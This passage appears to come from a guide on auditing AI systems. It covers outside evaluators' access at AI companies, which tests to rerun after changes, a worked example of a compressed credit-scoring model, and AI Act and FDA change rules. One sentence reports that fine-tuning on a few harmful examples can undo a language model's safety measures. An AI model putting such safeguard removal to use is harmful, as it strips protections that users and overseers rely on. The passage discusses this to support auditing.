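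Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, so METR can't check claims about the architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

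In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can access material including intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

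Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the pilot but argues, rightly given these terms, that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo can at least explain publicly how each restriction limits its conclusions.

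The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

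An audit can become misleading within days if the system changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that every finding state the assumptions it depends on, and that it lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the bank, this means deciding in advance which results each kind of change invalidates:

| Change | What still holds | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Test plan and pass marks | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, results by group, explanations; for a language model, probes and safety tests too |
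| Compression or lower precision | Checks of the training data | Both versions on the same cases, by group; calibration; attacks and proofs; reasons for refusal |
| New model version behind the same interface | The bank's own test cases | Every test of the language model |
| New processors or serving software | Checks of the training data and of the weights file | Repeated runs; cases near the refusal limit; comparison with stored answers |
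| New prompt or temperature | Checks of the weights file | Omitted facts, repeated runs, paraphrases |
| New reference group or explanation software | Accuracy and robustness results | The test on the logistic formula; leading reasons for a sample of refusals |
| New kind of applicant | Proofs that cover all valid inputs | Accuracy, calibration and explanations for that group |

A fine-tuned model needs the full set of tests again, even when the developer adds very little data. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A proof about the credit network also no longer applies after fine-tuning, because it covers only one exact set of weights.

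A vendor may replace its model without telling anyone. To catch this, the bank can run the same 200 statements every day and compare the extracted facts with stored answers. If ordinary variation changes two of the 200 answers on an average day, an alarm set at six changes would go off by chance about six times a year, and officers would learn to ignore it. An alarm set at eight would go off by chance about once every two and a half years, but it might miss a subtle update. The bank therefore still needs a contract that obliges the vendor to announce changes.

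### A compressed credit model

Suppose the bank moves its credit scoring to a platform that stores every model's weights in 4 bits. With the same rounding as before, the logistic formula's constant and its weight for missed payments fall slightly, and its weight for years in the job becomes zero.

On the 6,000 later loans, AUC falls only from 0.721 to 0.718, so a report on accuracy would show almost no change. But when the auditor runs both versions on the same people, 420 decisions differ, or 7%. The rounded formula refuses 310 people whom the original accepted and accepts 110 whom it refused. The rounded formula gives no credit for spending more than ten years in a job, which explains why 240 of the 310 have done so. Many of them are probably older, so the bank also has to check for age discrimination.

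The next table shows three applicants, with their main reasons for refusal in order of their Shapley values against all applicants.

| Applicant | Original formula | Rounded formula |
|---|---|---|
| Debts 45% of income, one missed payment, 20 years in the job | 5%, lend | 21%, refuse: debts, missed payment |
| Debts 55%, two missed payments, six years in the job | 44%, refuse: missed payments, debts | 47%, refuse: debts, missed payments |
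| Debts 50%, one missed payment, new job | 33%, refuse: debts, new job | 26%, refuse: debts, missed payment |

Counting changed decisions would reveal only the first of these cases. The other two people are refused either way, but the reasons in their letters should change. If the explanation software still uses the old weights, the third applicant's letter will give her new job as the reason, even though the current formula doesn't use it. The bank can catch this error by recalculating the reasons in a sample of letters with the current formula.

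### Substantial modifications and planned changes

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change to a system already in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment. If the bank had bought its model from a vendor and made such a change, it would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

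The Act sets no threshold for how many decisions must change before compliance is affected. In this case, nobody planned the rounding, and it moved 7 in 100 people across the refusal limit, while the bank's own maximum for retraining was 1 in 100. It is safer to treat the rounding as a substantial modification, even though AUC barely changed.

A provider can avoid much of this doubt by planning changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration has a detailed procedure for this, called the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer of a medical device describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software grades arthritis in knee X-rays might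 plan to retrain it on scans from two more types of machine, and to release the update only if accuracy stays within one percentage point on every type. That plan would not cover extending the software to grade arthritis in hips.

The bank could put a similar plan in its technical documentation. The plan might allow compression if three conditions hold: at most 1 in 100 decisions change overall and at most 2 in 100 in any group; the leading reason changes in at most 5 of 100 refusal letters; and the explanation software reads its weights from the live model. The rounded formula fails the first condition, so the bank would keep the original weights.
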